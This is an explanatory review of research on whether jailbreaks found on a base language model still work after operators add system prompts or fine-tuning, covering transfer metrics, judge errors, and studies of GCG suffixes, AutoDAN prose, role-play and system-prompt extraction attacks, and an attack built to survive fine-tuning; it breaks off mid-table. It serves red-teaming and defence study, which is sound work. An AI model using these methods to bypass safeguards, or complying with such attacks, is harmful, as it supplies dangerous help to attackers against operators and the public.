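# Do custom fine-tunes and system prompts stop a jailbreak from working on every deployment of a model?

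## How one model becomes many deployments, and how jailbreak transfer is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its safety training should make it refuse, such as explaining how to commit a serious crime. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a request placed in a role-playing scene. Others are optimised suffixes, which are strings that an automated search finds by targeting one particular model. These strings are often meaningless to people.

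People often use language models through products that other companies build on them. A developer such as OpenAI, Google or Meta trains a model to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. That shared model is the base model. (Some papers call it the "pretrained" model, a word that elsewhere means a raw model with no safety training.) An operator is a company or developer that builds a product, such as a bank's customer-service assistant or a tool for drafting contracts, on a base model it did not train. A deployment is one such product, including everything the operator has added to the model.

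In principle, a jailbreak found on a base model should fail on some of the products built from it. A jailbreak exploits the way a particular model reacts to a particular text, and an operator who changes the model's instructions or its weights (the billions of numbers that training sets) changes that reaction. But *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used base model as a shared attack surface: if its weaknesses survive customisation, an attacker who studies that one model threatens many products, including some not yet launched.

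Taken literally, the claim that custom fine-tunes and system prompts stop a jailbreak from working on every deployment is true if even one deployment resists one jailbreak. It is more useful to test how many deployments resist, and how reliably.

### What an operator changes and what it inherits

The easiest thing to change is the system prompt, text that the operator places before the user's messages to set the model's role and rules. Editing it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who run agents, systems that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. About half of the deployed agents (52%) had prompts shorter than 500 tokens (word fragments), which is less than a page of text, and a few had prompts longer than 10,000. In the accompanying interviews, the long prompts typically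 belonged to agents that serve outside clients and need extensive guardrails. People still write most of this text by hand, with or without a model's help, and only 9% of respondents used software that optimises prompts automatically. Two deployments with different system prompts can therefore differ very little or quite a lot.

Fine-tuning goes further and alters the weights. The operator collects example inputs with the answers it wants, starts from the base model's weights, and adjusts them to make the wanted answers more probable. In the notation that Tan and colleagues use, training minimises the average, over the operator's examples, of

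−Σ log p(next token of the wanted answer | the input and the answer so far)

where p is the probability the model assigns. Nothing in that expression refers to safety. Refusals survive only to the extent that the adjustments happen to leave them intact, and even harmless data can weaken them.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For each large grid of weights that it modifies, LoRA learns two thin grids whose product is added to the original. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 (the rank is the width of the thin grids) holds about 131,000, under 1% as many. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends LoRA because it is cheaper and needs less data, and full fine-tuning where quality has to be as high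 as possible. LoRA restricts the form that changes to the weights can take, but a small adapter doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

Filters are separate programs that check the user's message, the model's answer or both. A provider, the company that hosts the model for operators, can run filters on all its customers' traffic, and an operator can add its own. Providers may also screen the data customers submit for fine-tuning. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested the main services and found that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock platform screened for harmful training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

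| Part of the deployment | Who decides it | Does it vary between deployments? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety training of the base model | Developer | No, though fine-tuning can erode it |
| Filters on traffic and on training data | Provider | Little, among customers of one hosted service |
| System prompt | Operator | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, full or LoRA | Operator, within what the provider allows | Yes, where it happens at all |
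| Operator's own filters, tool permissions and human approvals | Operator | Yes |

An operator can instead download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on its own machines. The safety training comes with the weights, but the provider's filters don't, so the operator has to build its own or go without.

Many operators focus on the measures in the last row of the table. In Notion, Amplify and Vercel's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, 73% of respondents said they manage their agents through human approvals and 60% through access controls. These measures limit what a jailbroken agent can do to a company's systems, but they do much less to stop a chatbot from writing a harmful answer. Only 15% named safety or policy violations among the things they watch most closely in production, so a fair number of operators might not notice a successful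 jailbreak.

### How many operators fine-tune

Far fewer operators retrain a model than write a prompt for it. The same survey, which drew 1,053 responses in May and June 2026, asked which techniques people use to adapt a model's behaviour for their product. Respondents could choose several: 80% chose prompting, 26% fine-tuning and 22% reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example). *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) also reports that 48% had no fine-tuning pipeline and that about 68% worked in organisations of fewer than 100 people, so relatively few respondents came from large companies.

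Other surveys found higher rates of fine-tuning. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, from a company that sells tools for building agents, gathered 1,340 responses in late 2025 and found that 57% of organisations were not fine-tuning, so up to 43% were. Amplify Partners reported 41% in 2025. The fall from 41% to 26% in a year may be real, but the two surveys used separate samples and may have worded the question differently.

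These figures count respondents, so someone who fine-tunes a model for one of five products counts the same as someone who does it for all five. Pan and colleagues used interviews to study 20 deployed agents in depth. Fourteen ran on off-the-shelf models with no weight tuning, five used supervised fine-tuning (three of them only for selected enterprise clients), and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Four of the five that used supervised fine-tuning also ran untuned models. Teams said they stuck to prompts because tuning takes a lot of work and has to be redone when the provider upgrades the base model. The sample is small and was recruited largely through the researchers' contacts, so it can't be used to estimate a percentage for the industry, but it is consistent with the surveys in showing that prompt-only deployments are the norm.

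Provider restrictions are pushing the same way, at least for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026. From January 6, 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

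Google still offers tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes how customers upload a dataset, ideally of at least 100 to 500 examples, and choose an adapter size. Its sample code tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova models, a range of Meta's Llama 3 models and only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

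Customisation is growing among open-weight models. Forrester's *The market is finally making fine tuned models happen* lists Thomson Reuters, the legal software company Harvey and the insurer Travelers among firms that have released models tuned on their own data, though it calls the pace across most enterprises "still a relative trickle". Some of these firms change the model a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters began with LoRA on commercial models and found that the target tasks improved while other abilities got worse. It then switched to continued training of an open-weight model, followed by several further stages. A deployment like that differs from its base model much more than one with a 400-token prompt does.

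The way products are customized makes the claim harder to support. Products built on closed models differ mostly in their prompts and filters, which don't change the model's weights. Products with altered weights often start from models that anyone can download, so an attacker can have white-box access to the base model (its weights and internal states) and search for jailbreaks on it for as long as they like.

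### What it means for a jailbreak to carry over

A jailbreak may work on a base model while a bank's assistant built on that model refuses the identical text. Whether customisation has protected the bank depends on which question about transfer one is asking, and discussions often merge several.

One measure of jailbreak transfer is whether the exact string still works on another model. Most transfer experiments use this measure because it is easy to automate: researchers generate prompts on one model, send them unchanged to another, and count how many succeed. It also matches an attacker with very little access to the target. In what Tan and colleagues call the no-box setting, the attacker has white-box access to the base model but no contact with the fine-tuned target, and so must prepare the text in advance without feedback.

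But anyone who can use a public product can see its replies, which researchers call black-box access. A person who sees a refusal can keep the idea behind the jailbreak and reword it to suit the bank's assistant. So a low success rate for exact strings is only weak evidence that the same strategy would fail after rewording. A slight change in the weights may stop a meaningless suffix from working, while an approach that exploits a general habit of the model may need only a new opening sentence.

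To tell whether a deployment is easier or harder to break overall than its base model, researchers have to run new attacks and plain harmful requests on both. Reusing old prompts can't settle this, and can even suggest the opposite of the right answer. Suppose a fine-tuned product blocks four out of five jailbreak strings found on its base model, but answers 15% of harmful requests with no jailbreak, compared with 2% for the base model. A study of string transfer would count the fine-tuning as protective, even though the product is less safe than its base model.

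### The three rates

Take N attack prompts, a source model on which somebody made them, and a target model. Let S be the number that succeed on the source, T the number that succeed on the target, and B the number that succeed on both. Then:

Attack success rate = S / N on the source, and T / N on the target

Transfer success rate = B / N

Conditional transfer rate = B / S

Tan and colleagues use the joint form of the transfer success rate, which counts a prompt only if it jailbreaks both models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) uses a conditional definition, in which a jailbreak is transferable if success on the source model implies success on the target.

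A worked example, with 100 prompts, the base model as source and one deployment as target:

| | Succeeds on deployment | Fails on deployment | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds on base model | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Fails on base model | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The attack success rate is 50% on the base model and 30% on the deployment. The transfer success rate is 25% and the conditional transfer rate is 50%. A reader could mistake any of these four numbers for "the transfer rate".

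The transfer success rate equals the source's attack success rate times the conditional rate, here 50% × 50% = 25%. A low transfer success rate can therefore mean either that the attack rarely works on the source or that few working prompts carry over. For example, if 10 prompts out of 100 break the base model and 9 of those also break the deployment, the transfer success rate is only 9%, but the conditional rate is 90%, because customisation stopped just one of the 10 working prompts. The conditional rate is the better test of whether differences between deployments block jailbreaks, because it counts only prompts that work on the source. When researchers first discard the prompts that fail on the source, N equals S and the two rates are the same.

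Angell and colleagues instead measure how predictable transfer is. They give every prompt a strength score on the source model and test how well that score separates the prompts that succeed on the target from those that fail. Their statistic, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher source score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A pair of models could score close to 1 even if only a handful of prompts succeeded on the target.

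### Where the numbers go wrong

These rates all depend on a judge, the rule or program that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. The crudest judges search the answer for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and count everything else as a success. Angell and colleagues point out that this ignores whether the answer contains harmful information relevant to the request. This problem is worse with customised products. An assistant tuned to write database queries may respond to a harmful request with a useless query, and a shop's chatbot may reply that it can help with orders and returns. A phrase-matching judge would score both as jailbreaks because neither contains a stock refusal. It can also miss a successful jailbreak when a model apologises and then complies.

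Better judges rate the content of the answer. Angell's group and Murphy's both used StrongREJECT, in which a language model scores each answer from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). In the version Murphy and colleagues describe, the score combines whether the model refused with how specific and convincing the answer was. The score includes quality because many jailbreaks that make a model more willing to answer harmful requests also make its answers worse.

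Another error comes from counting harmful requests that the target would have answered without the jailbreak. Suppose the deployment in the worked example complies with 10 of the requests when asked plainly, and all 10 are among the 25 that succeeded on both models. The jailbreak made no difference to those 10. Without them, 15 of the remaining 40 carry over, so the conditional rate is 37.5% rather than 50%. The distinction doesn't matter to an attacker, who gets an answer either way, but it does matter to anyone asking whether a jailbreak survives customisation. Sending the plain requests to each model as a baseline, as Murphy and colleagues did, corrects the error.

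Chance also tends to make customisation look more protective than it is. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. Suppose each of 100 prompts works half the time. If a study draws one answer per prompt from the base model, about 50 will succeed. If it sends those 50 to the same model again, about 25 will succeed. The conditional transfer rate is then 50%, as in the worked example, even though the model hasn't changed. A study that draws a single answer per prompt therefore needs a second run on the source model as a control before attributing any failure to the system prompt or the fine-tuning.

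Angell and colleagues address this problem by drawing ten answers per prompt. They use the mean score to measure the jailbreak's strength and the highest score to decide whether it succeeded, with a threshold of 0.5 on the target. If the draws are independent, a prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of counting as a success, so spurious failures become very rare. However, using the highest score can hide real protection. If customisation cuts a prompt's chance of working from 90% to 20% per try, the prompt still has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A user who can retry has roughly that chance of success, while a user limited to one attempt has a 20% chance.

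Averaging transfer rates over several deployments also hides how many jailbreaks work on all of them. Suppose 50 prompts break the base model, and two products built on it each let 25 of them through. The conditional rate is 50% for both products. An attacker has 25 jailbreaks that work on both if the same prompts get through each time, but none if the two sets don't overlap. Telling these cases apart requires counting how many deployments each prompt breaks.

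## What a different system prompt does to a jailbreak

A system prompt reaches the model as text. The software behind a deployment puts the operator's instructions first and the user's message after them, and the model computes each word of its answer from the whole sequence. Deployments that differ only in their prompts have identical weights, so the whole difference between them lies in the first item after the bar in

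p(next token | system prompt, user's message, answer so far)

Someone who searches for a jailbreak string on a model with no system prompt fits the string to that context. If a bank deploys the same model with its own system prompt, the bank's instructions come before the string and may make a refusal more or less likely.

Developers also train models to rank the operator's text above the user's, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues introduced it in 2024, according to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). *IH-Challenge* gives OpenAI's current order as system message, developer message, user message, then the output of tools such as a search engine. The system message belongs to the model's provider, so an operator's prompt counts as a developer message and ranks second. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow the same order,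 according to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026).

Guo and colleagues define the rule with sets. Let B₀ be all possible answers. Going down the ranks, let Cᵢ be the answers that the instructions at rank i allow. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets share any answer, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model should pick from the answers that remain at the end. If the operator forbids revealing a passcode and a user demands it, no answer satisfies both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's demand.

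This rule protects only against what the higher-ranked text excludes. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) counts a jailbreak as a failure of the hierarchy when the resulting behaviour conflicts with higher-priority instructions. If an operator's prompt says only that the model is a cheerful writing coach, a request for help with a crime doesn't conflict with it, so any refusal has to come from the base model's safety training or the provider's instructions. A prompt that limits the assistant to questions about bank accounts rules out the same request, even if it doesn't mention safety.

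### Carrying jailbreaks from one system prompt to another

*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024), an early direct test, used GPT-3.5 and several versions of two open-weight families, Llama 2 and Vicuna. For each model, an automated tool started from 77 templates and 100 questions and generated 300 jailbreaks under each of three conditions. The conditions were no system prompt, a short generic one ("You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant"), and a paragraph-long one telling the model to avoid harmful, illegal or biased content and not to give false information. The researchers then ran each set of 300 under the other two conditions, and a classifier trained on human judgements marked the answers. Every jailbreak had worked under the condition that produced it, so the results measure how often a jailbreak that works under one condition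 also works under another.

| Model | Found with none, run under short | Found with none, run under long | Found under long, run with none | Found under long, run under short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 13.6% | 91.0% | 83.6% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 31.0% | 7.0% | 36.3% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 91.7% | 32.7% | 67.7% | 97.0% |
| Vicuna-7b | 91.0% | 85.7% | 94.0% | 91.7% |
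| Vicuna-13b | 95.0% | 93.7% | 95.7% | 97.7% |

System prompts did block jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, as the claim says, and even the short generic sentence stopped five in six of those found without it. But 91% of the jailbreaks found under the long prompt still worked with no system prompt. This is probably because a search under a strict prompt keeps only the strings that get past it, and most of those still work under a laxer one. An attacker who doesn't know a product's instructions would therefore do better to search against strict ones. That search takes longer, but the transfer rates don't show how much longer, because each set contained 300 jailbreaks by design.

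The asymmetry is weaker on the other models. On Llama-2-7b-chat, almost two thirds of the jailbreaks found under the long prompt still failed when that prompt was removed. On Vicuna, jailbreaks worked between 81% and 98% of the time whichever way they were moved. Vicuna's makers had not trained it on human feedback, as OpenAI and Meta had trained the other models in the table, so it may have had little tendency to refuse that a system prompt could strengthen. On Llama-2-13b-chat, the short prompt was worse than no prompt against jailbreaks found under the long one, which worked 97% of the time with the short prompt and 68% with no system prompt.

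The comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of content, because the long prompt was also the only one about safety. A further experiment suggests that on some models the content matters less than it seems. The researchers reworded each system prompt, keeping its meaning and approximate length, and reran the jailbreaks found under the original. On Llama-2-7b-chat, only 29% survived a rewording of the long prompt, fewer than survived its deletion. Most of those strings were so fragile that almost any change to the text around them would break them. Some of the loss may also be due to chance, since the study reports no rerun under the unchanged prompt. On GPT-3.5, 68% survived the rewording, so neither fragility nor chance can explain why only 14% survived when the long prompt replaced an empty one.

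### A hundred system prompts on one base model

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested 100 system prompts on gemma-3-4b-it, a small open-weight model from Google. Another language model wrote the system prompts to imitate six patterns of real deployment: safety rules, tone, role, limits on format or domain, task instructions and specialist subjects. The researchers ran the same 2,622 attack prompts under each system prompt, and the attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Random variation would move each rate by only about one percentage point, so it doesn't explain the spread.

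It is less clear what the spread means for transfer, because Helm and colleagues report averages and not which attacks worked under which system prompt. The success rates for the strictest and laxest deployments add up to 101.7%, so at least 1.7% of the attack prompts must have worked in both, and at most 22.1% can have. This means that between 8% and 100% of the attacks that broke the strictest deployment also broke the laxest. At 100%, any jailbreak that gets through the strict deployment also gets through the lax one. If the overlap is only 8%, the two have almost entirely separate weaknesses and an attacker needs different strings for each. The GPT-3.5 results above are closer to the 100% case, and the Llama-2-7b-chat results fall somewhere between the two.

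Helm and colleagues also don't break the results down by pattern, so it isn't clear whether the safety rules produced the low rates and the role descriptions the high ones.

The success rates are also overstated. The judge counted any answer of at least ten characters as a success if it contained none of 30 stock refusal phrases. The attack set included 254 harmless questions as controls, which could make up over two fifths of the roughly 580 "successes" under the strictest prompt. When the researchers had a language model judge a sample of answers from 79 models, average success fell from 51% to 23%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger gap for attacks written in languages with little training data, which scored 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% with a stricter evaluator.

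A system prompt that sets the model's tone can also change how it words a refusal, so some of the range from 22% to 80% could come from wording alone.

### When an ordinary prompt helps the attacker

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, avoided most of these problems. They generated jailbreaks with no system prompt, then ran the same text under everyday system prompts. The models always chose the most probable next word, which removed chance from the comparison. GPT-4 judged the answers, and only those it gave the top score counted as successes. It agreed with human annotators on 92% of a test sample, compared with 62% for keyword matching.

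The main experiment tested three kinds of attack on seven open-weight models, using five system prompts that each described a personality, such as conscientious or anxious. In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack succeed more often than it did with no system prompt. Plain harmful requests failed every time, with or without a personality, so the prompts made the models easier to jailbreak without simply switching off their refusals.

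Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts, drawn at random from a public collection that users had contributed to. These are closer to what an operator might write. The attack in this test needs to see the probabilities that the model assigns to words. Some of the results, over 50 harmful requests:

| System prompt | Success on Llama-2-7B | Success on Llama-2-13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 14% |
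| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Executive assistant | 10% | 38% |
| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |

All 15 roles raised the attack's success rate on the smaller model. On the larger one, 11 raised it, three lowered it and one had no effect. The roles rank so differently on the two models that an operator couldn't guess from a job description whether it would raise or lower the rate.

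The conditional transfer rate leaves out jailbreaks that fail on the base model but work under a system prompt. On Llama-2-7B, 1 of 50 jailbreaks worked with no system prompt, and 43 worked under the writing coach's. Nearly all of those 43 had failed on the base model, so a study that first threw out the failures would have missed them. An attacker who tests strings on the base model and keeps only the ones that work would miss them too.

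System prompts cut success sharply in some pairings of attack and model. An attack that used white-box access succeeded 54% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B with no system prompt and 2% of the time under the agreeable personality. Other models were so weak that the prompt barely mattered. These experiments came closest to a jailbreak that works on every deployment with Mistral-7B, where the attack used in the role test succeeded 98% of the time with no system prompt and between 92% and 100% under the five personalities. The failure rates in the six conditions add up to 18%, so at least 82% of those jailbreaks worked in all six, even if every failure was on a different request.

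The largest jumps may not hold for other models, requests or settings. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024. Under the conscientious personality, the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, and the jump recurred on an expanded set of 520 requests. But on two other collections of harmful requests, the attack failed every time under every prompt. When the model chose its words partly at random, as models do in most products, the rate with no system prompt rose from 2% to 20% and the gaps between personalities narrowed.

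To see what the prompts change inside the model, Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama-2-13B's internal state just before it answered. The classifier separated successful jailbreaks from failures almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.97. Each personality's average position along the classifier's axis correlated with its jailbreak success rate at 0.94. The correlation was only 0.61 for the role prompts, which were not in the classifier's training data. A system prompt therefore seems to move the model closer to refusing or further from it before the first word of the answer, although a correlation doesn't establish that this movement causes the refusals.

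Knowing the operator's prompt in advance helped very little here. When the researchers ran the search with the personality prompt in place, success rates changed by four points or less on six of the seven models, and the largest change on the seventh was a 12-point drop. About 80% of the strings came out identical. Searching under the strict prompt helped much more on GPT-3.5, plausibly because a safety instruction gives the search an obstacle to overcome, while a description of an anxious person doesn't.

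### The same attacks on thousands of custom chatbots

Laboratory prompts only approximate real products. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested seven fixed attacks on custom GPTs, chatbots people build on ChatGPT by writing instructions and adding files or tools. The paper gives its sample as 14,904 chatbots, but its counts by category imply that only about 4,650 were attacked. It also tested the same seven attacks on eight of OpenAI's own models, including ChatGPT-4.

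| Attack | Share of custom GPTs it worked on | Worked on plain ChatGPT-4? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play scene | 96.5% | Yes |
| Request for the hidden system prompt | 92.9% | No |
| Phishing email | 91.2% | No |
| Social-engineering message | 80.1% | No |
| Malicious code, requested through fiction | 69.5% | Yes |
| Reverse psychology | 51.4% | No |
| Persona that ignores all rules | 6.0% | Yes |

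The last row is the strongest evidence for the claim in real products, because that jailbreak works on the shared model but fails on 94% of the chatbots built on it. The first row is the strongest evidence against it, because a single unchanged text worked on almost every chatbot. In this study, success depended far more on the attack than on the chatbot.

The comparison with ChatGPT-4 is loose because the chatbots may have run on a different base model. When the researchers asked a subset of them which model they ran on, 87 of the 124 that answered named GPT-4 Turbo, which wasn't among the eight models tested, though a chatbot's account of its own model isn't very reliable. The low rate for the rule-ignoring persona may therefore have nothing to do with custom instructions. A different base model could also explain why nine in ten custom GPTs fulfilled the phishing request that plain ChatGPT-4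 refused, a gap that might otherwise suggest customisation weakened refusals.

The per-chatbot results don't depend on that comparison. Across the seven named categories in the store, only 20 chatbots, or 0.47%, resisted all seven attacks. About 31% were vulnerable to six of them and 2.5% to all seven. Three of the attacks each worked on more than 90% of the chatbots. Individuals made many of the custom GPTs, and the ones whose origins the researchers traced date from the store's first months, so a bank's assistant may well resist attacks better.

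### Prompts written for function and prompts written for safety

The long prompt that did so well on GPT-3.5 was a set of safety rules, but most operators write prompts to get a job done. Results from custom GPTs suggest that the job makes a difference. The request for malicious code worked on 88% of programming chatbots and 39% of image generators. Restricting a chatbot to coding questions doesn't block a harmful coding question, because it is still on the permitted subject.

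Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how much the purpose of a prompt matters on newer models. They wrote system prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification, and tried them on 13 models. They then used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones that it refuses, and let z convert a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. Then

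d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more of everything.

The system prompts mostly changed c, the threshold for refusing. It averaged 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower under the refusal prompts on all 13 models. If d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, is 2.4, close to the reported averages, a model would refuse 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones under the refusal prompts, and 74% and 4% under the answering prompts. Stressing refusal rather than answering therefore adds only eight percentage points to refusals of harmful requests, and it also adds three to refusals of harmless ones. The choice of model affected d′ far more than the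 prompt did.

Three of the models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were current frontier systems, but each answered only 28 to 30 different requests. All the requests were also plain, with no attack added, and how a model handles plain requests is a poor guide to how it handles attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that plain requests about violent crime got unsafe answers 1.6% of the time, while attacks built on the same requests succeeded at least 14.8% of the time.

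The best evidence from a more recent model under attack comes from Guo and colleagues' work at OpenAI on instruction-priority training. They started with simple rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model, without safety guardrails, wrote user messages intended to break each rule, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them within a fixed budget. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward whenever its answer kept to the rule. In tests by people who could adapt their attacks as they went, it followed the higher-ranked instruction 63.8% of the time before this training and 88.2% afterwards. Its average on a wider set of 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, but people preferred its ordinary chat answers slightly less often.

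The gain carried over to harmful requests, even though the researchers had left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because a program can't grade them reliably. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. This is strong evidence that newer models can stick to a written safety rule much better than GPT-3.5 did. The result is less reassuring for an operator whose prompt contains no such rule, because the model then has nothing to rank above the attack.

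Even written rules fail fairly often on models without such training. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, reports that models are only moderately accurate at resolving conflicts between instructions and sometimes follow the lower-ranked instruction more reliably than the higher-ranked one. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) attributes some failures to the model giving the user's request too much weight internally.

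A prompt written only for function is not a dependable defence. It may happen to stop a particular attack string from working, as the performance engineer prompt did on Llama-2-13B, or it may make the attack several times more successful. Prompts with explicit limits have worked better, at least on models that follow the hierarchy well. Ogundoyin and colleagues found that the custom GPTs that resisted several attacks typically had stricter instructions with clear ethical boundaries. Commercial products open to outsiders may also have such instructions, since those products tended to have the long prompts in Pan and colleagues' interviews. If so, the public deployments an attacker can most easily try are also the most likely to have instructions that help resist a jailbreak.

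## Jailbreaks carried from a base model to its fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning might stop jailbreaks more reliably than a system prompt does, because it changes the model itself and not just the text the model reads. In the most direct test of this, Tan and colleagues made five fine-tuned versions of each of eight base models and checked how many jailbreaks found on the base models still worked on the 40 resulting models.

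The base models were open-weight chat models with roughly 7 to 13 billion weights, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families. The researchers fine-tuned each one separately on five public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol contain programming tasks, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. The datasets hold between 8,000 and 80,000 examples, and each fine-tuning run made one pass through its dataset.

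In these no-box experiments, the attacker can study the base model but not the target. The attacker also knows which base model the target comes from. This assumption is realistic because some companies name their base model, and Tan and colleagues cite methods that identify it from a product's replies with over 90% accuracy.

Without a jailbreak, both the base models and their fine-tuned versions answered almost none of the researchers' harmful requests, so nearly all the successes below are due to the jailbreaks.

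### Ordinary optimised suffixes

For each base model, the researchers used a standard search called GCG to produce suffixes for 100 harmful requests, then sent the same requests and suffixes to the five fine-tuned versions. For comparison, they ran the search directly on each fine-tuned version, as an attacker who had obtained its weights could. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The figures for fine-tuned versions are averages over the five.

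| Base model | Success on the base model | Transfer success rate | Estimated conditional rate | Search run directly on the fine-tuned versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b | 45% | 24.4% | 54% | 47.4% |
| Llama-2-13b | 24% | 9.4% | 39% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3-8b | 34% | 12.4% | 36% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-7b | 43% | 17.2% | 40% | 43.8% |
| Qwen-7b | 48% | 17.8% | 37% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 54% | 30.0% | 56% | 59.0% |
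| Gemma-7b | 64% | 24.4% | 38% | 65.0% |
| Baichuan2-7b | 72% | 39.6% | 55% | 70.2% |

Attackers who searched on the base model succeeded, on average, less than half as often as those who searched on the target. This supports the claim that customisation hinders jailbreaks, but the low transfer success rates are partly due to GCG's failures on the base model itself. Among the suffixes that did work on the base model, about 46% also worked on a given fine-tuned version across all eight models, so fine-tuning stopped slightly more than half of them. On two other collections of harmful requests, the share that transferred ranged from 30% to 63%, depending on the model.

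These conditional rates are estimates based on the assumption that the base models and their fine-tuned versions were tested on the same prompts, which seems likely but isn't stated in the paper. The rate for Llama-2-13b is based on only 24 working suffixes, so the true rate could easily be 20 points higher or lower. Chance may also explain some of the failures, since Tan and colleagues report no second run on the base model.

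The success rates in the first and last columns differ by less than six percentage points in every case, so searching directly on a fine-tuned model worked about as often as searching on its base model. Fine-tuning therefore changed which suffixes worked without reducing how many an attacker could find. It gives an operator some protection, but only while the fine-tuned weights stay private.

The subject of the training data made little difference. On Llama-2-7b, the transfer success rate was between 21% and 27% for all five versions, and 25% for the one trained on school maths.

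These averages don't show how many suffixes worked on all five versions of a model. On Llama-2-7b, about 45 suffixes worked on the base model and 21 of those worked on the most resistant version, so at most 21 can have worked on all five. If each version had blocked suffixes independently of the others, only about two would have worked on all five. The real number is probably between two and 21. Tan and colleagues used the base model's internal states to predict, with roughly 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks would carry over to a version left out of the predictor's training. That would be very hard unless the same jailbreaks tended to work on different versions.

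### Readable jailbreaks

The researchers also tested AutoDAN, an automated search that produces readable prose instead of meaningless strings. Its results depended heavily on the base model. On DeepSeek-7b, it succeeded on all 100 requests, and 78.6% of those jailbreaks carried over to the average fine-tuned version. On Llama-2-13b, it succeeded only five times, so the 2.8% transfer success rate there mostly reflects how rarely the attack works on that model.

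Across the eight models combined, about 63% of AutoDAN's working jailbreaks carried over, versus 46% of GCG's. AutoDAN also had the higher rate on seven of the eight models. The comparison covers only one method of each kind, but it fits the idea that a jailbreak written in ordinary language, like AutoDAN's, depends less on the exact weights than a meaningless string like GCG's does.

For operators of models like DeepSeek-7b, fine-tuning offered little protection even against an attack that nobody had adapted to survive it.

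### An attack designed to survive fine-tuning

Neither search accounts for fine-tuning, but an attacker who expects a fine-tuned target can prepare for it. Tan and colleagues designed an attack that favours jailbreaks likely to carry over. It needs white-box access to the base model and a few of its other fine-tuned versions, but no contact with the target.

| Base model | AutoDAN: transfer success rate | AutoDAN: conditional rate | Purpose-built attack: transfer success rate | Purpose-built attack: conditional rate |
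| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b | 6.2% | 34% | 69.6% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13b | 2.8% | 56% | 62.6% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8b | 19.4% | 42% | 75.8% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-7b | 78.6% | 79% | 89.0% | 89% |
| Qwen-7b | 52.4% | 64% | 71.0% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 60.6% | 72% | 86.2% | 86% |
| Gemma-7b | 28.2% | 52% | 67.2% | 67% |
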